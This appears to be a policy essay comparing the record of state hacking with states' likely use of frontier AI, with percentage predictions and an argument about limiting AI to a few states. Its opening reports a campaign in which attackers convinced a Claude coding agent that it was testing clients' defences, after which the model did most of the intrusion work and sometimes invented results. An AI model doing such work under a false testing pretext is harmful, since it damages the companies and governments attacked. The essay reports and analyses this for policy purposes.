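In September 2025 Anthropic detected a hacking campaign that used its coding agent, a version of Claude that can carry out long tasks on a computer by itself. The company attributed the campaign with high confidence to a group sponsored by the Chinese state. Beijing routinely rejects such accusations. *Sovereign by necessity?* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026) describes how the hackers persuaded the model that it was testing its clients' defences. The model then did an estimated 80 to 90% of the tactical work against about 30 companies and government bodies, finding and exploiting flaws, stealing passwords, moving through networks and sorting the stolen data. People stepped in only at a few decision points.

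Few of the intrusions succeeded. The hackers' other tools were mostly open source, and the model sometimes invented results, so people had to check its work. Still, the operation suggests that a state will hand spying over to AI as soon as it can, and will use a rival's product to do it.

Anthropic published its findings in November 2025, two months after detecting the Chinese hacking campaign. The ten secret programmes whose dates are best known took a median of eight years to be exposed. The campaign was exposed sooner because the model ran on Anthropic's computers, where the company could see the hackers' requests. This let an American company act as an outside check on China, but a state that runs a model on its own computers has no such check.

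### How far frontier AI resembles hacking

Fewer states have frontier AI than have strong hackers. The United States and China control about 90% of the computing power for AI, according to Nolan. This makes the record a better guide to how states with frontier AI would treat everyone else, especially the cases in which the target was far behind, such as the governments that bought rigged Crypto machines. It is less useful for predicting how those states would treat each other, because hacking has never been a contest between only two states.

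The record is a strong guide on secrecy. Governments can hide what they do with a model at least as well as they hid their taps and implants, and the NSA's refusal to discuss Mythos is its usual practice. Cutting off access is harder to hide because customers notice at once. Just Security points out that the government does not publish letters like the one of 12 June, which became public that day because Anthropic announced it.

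States also relied on private companies to tap cables and collect emails, and those companies mostly complied, some under legal compulsion. Companies matter even more for frontier AI because they build the models and usually run them, which could make them better able to restrain states. But Anthropic lost the Pentagon's business when it refused to comply, and the Pentagon found other suppliers within months. The earlier pattern seems to hold, so states' dependence on companies makes the record a stronger guide to how they will use frontier AI.

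Frontier AI spreads much faster than secret hacking tools did. RAND found that unknown software flaws stayed secret for almost seven years on average. In April 2026 an early version of Mythos became the first model to finish a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, succeeding in three of ten attempts. In July British and American government testers gave what appears to be the same task to Kimi K3, a Chinese model whose developer planned to let anyone download and run it. It succeeded once in ten attempts, while the best American models by then managed six or seven. Asia Society's *Misdiagnosing the U.S.–China AI Race* estimates the gap between the best American and Chinese models at two or three months, down from more than a year. In Lawfare, Alvin Graylin and Jon Rosenwasser argue that export controls cannot stop the spread.

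Rapid diffusion makes the record a weaker guide, because other states could catch up before the leading states settled into habits. But other states may not catch up that quickly. On a harder test, which required taking full control of a web browser's engine, Kimi K3 failed all 41 tasks, while the best closed models solved about 20. Such comparisons also leave out models that companies have not released.

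A target can end many hacking capabilities once it knows about them. Microsoft's fix closed the flaw behind EternalBlue, and Crypto's customers could buy other machines. A target can't disable another state's AI model this way, because after it fixes one flaw, that state can use the model to look for another. The state can also cut off its own customers' access within hours, unless it has let them download the model. These differences make the record a weaker guide, and it probably understates how long a few states could keep their advantage if the technology did not spread.

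The comparison between past capabilities and frontier AI is weakest on the scale of possible harm. NotPetya, which did perhaps $10 billion of damage, is among the worst cyberattacks known. Britain's cyber agency estimated in March 2026 that a full attempt at a simulated attack with a leading public model cost about £65, so a state could soon attack thousands of networks at once. The prospect of more harm might make governments more careful, as it did when American officials feared that hacking Iraq's banks would damage the world economy. It might also tempt a state to attack if it thought it could win quickly. Nothing in the record shows how a government behaves when it believes a secret capability could decide a conflict with another great power.

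### Predictions

The percentages in the table are judgements based on the cases. They assume that a few states hold the most capable AI for five years, with no outside check on how they treat others, and they would be lower if the technology spread quickly.

| Prediction | Confidence | What would refute it |
|---|---|---|
| Members use AI to spy on the governments of allies outside the club | 95% | Full target lists or usage logs that contain no allied officials |
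| A member cuts off or withholds a leading model from an ally without consulting it | 90% | Five years in which members consult allies before every such restriction |
| Outsiders learn of the first serious covert use against them from a leak, a company or a victim | 85% | The member responsible discloses it first |
| A member uses AI in an attack that damages or shuts down infrastructure in a weaker state | 80% | Thorough investigations of the main outages that find no member's involvement |
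| No member does this to another great power in peacetime | 75% | One such attack, with published evidence of who did it |
| No member lets an outside state inspect how its spies and armed forces use AI | 90% | Foreign inspectors who examine an agency's systems and can publish their findings |

The first prediction, that states with frontier AI will spy on their allies, is the safest because the United States and Britain did so even when people had to read the results. A model that transcribes, translates and summarises calls makes a deputy minister's worth collecting as well as a chancellor's. This prediction will also take the longest to test, because if no spying has come to light after five years, that might only mean that nobody has leaked the lists of targets.

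Allies will notice immediately when they lose access to a frontier model, and the US government has already restricted access once without consulting them. Such cut-offs will probably be short when they hurt the supplying state's own companies, which lose customers to Chinese models that nobody can switch off. I think there is about a 70% chance that a state cutting off an ally's access to a widely sold model will restore it within three months.

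The history of satellite navigation suggests that allies will not rely on access to another state's frontier AI. Woodward and Rogoyski write that Europe paid for its own system, Galileo, despite decades of alliance with Washington, partly because the United States could deny others its GPS signal in a crisis.

The prediction about disclosure is based on the record of past exposures and on the framework that the White House finished in August but did not publish. This prediction is less certain than the first two because a company may disclose a campaign quickly, as Anthropic did with the Chinese one, though companies have been much less forthcoming about their own governments.

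Russia attacked Ukraine's power supply and, according to Britain and the EU, Poland's. The United States reportedly helped destroy Iran's centrifuges. China, Russia and the United States have all faced accusations of planting access in one another's networks or those of close rivals, but no public evidence shows any of them deliberately shutting down another's infrastructure in peacetime. The most likely reason is fear of retaliation. Confidence that this restraint will continue is only 75% because AI could weaken that fear if a government believed it could attack without being identified or disable its rival's response.

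Inspecting a model is easy to confuse with inspecting how it is used. Britain's institute examines what a model can do, and Washington has wavered over allowing even that. Nobody outside the American government can examine what the NSA does with Mythos. More testing of companies' models, which states might well agree to, would not refute the prediction.

Someone who thinks the great powers mostly engaged in accepted forms of spying could agree with the first prediction and still doubt the fourth, which depends on fewer cases.

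### The case for a club

The best argument for limiting frontier AI to a few states is that fewer holders mean fewer chances of catastrophe. Suppose that each state with the most capable AI has a 1% chance each year of causing a disaster, through an accident, a theft or deliberate use, and that these chances are independent. Over ten years, the chance of at least one disaster is 1 − 0.99³⁰, or about 26%, with three holders, and 1 − 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 95%, with thirty. For the two risks to be equal, each of the three would have to be almost ten times as dangerous as each of the thirty.

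The figures are invented, and the real chances are not independent, since a race between two holders could make both careless. But the argument does not depend on the club's members being kind. They could make a global disaster less likely and still spy on everyone outside the club. Anyone who thinks a catastrophe is a serious possibility may reasonably accept that spying, though the people spied on would mostly be foreigners with no say in the decision.

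The argument also works only if the club can keep others out. The American framework does not restrict freely downloadable models, according to Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026). If such models keep catching up with the frontier within months, there may be many holders of frontier AI whatever the club does. The Stimson Center's *We Can't Let the Mythos Moment Consolidate AI Power* adds that fear of being cut off may push countries towards Chinese AI.

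The other argument for a club is that its members would restrain one another. The obvious test is the Five Eyes, which have shared an exclusive capability for 80 years. Their custom against spying on one another seems to have held fairly well, but the published record contains no case in which one member made another stop an operation against outsiders. Britain and the United States shared cable data and a list of targets that included aid organisations, and Britain, Canada and Australia helped the United States soften the UN resolution on privacy.

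Members may have objected in private, and journalists have published only a small part of Snowden's files, so the silence is weak evidence. But other partnerships support the same conclusion. West Germany's service disliked the American wish to sell rigged machines to NATO allies, but the sales continued and the service eventually sold its share of the company. Denmark ended the NSA's access to its cables after learning that its own government was a target. Partners protected themselves or left, and outsiders benefited only by accident. Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand received no exemption in June 2026, despite 80 years of partnership.

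A club that included rivals might expose more of its members' spying than the Five Eyes, who seldom publicise one another's operations. Russia's Kaspersky exposed the Equation Group, and American companies and agencies exposed Volt Typhoon. If the United States and China were both members, each would have a reason to reveal what the other did to third countries, but also to stay quiet about practices they shared. The one promise Washington extracted from Beijing, in 2015, was about protecting companies' secrets. The chance that members would regularly stop one another from spying on outsiders is perhaps 10%. A few documented cases in which one member's objection ended another's operation against a non-member would show that this estimate is too low.
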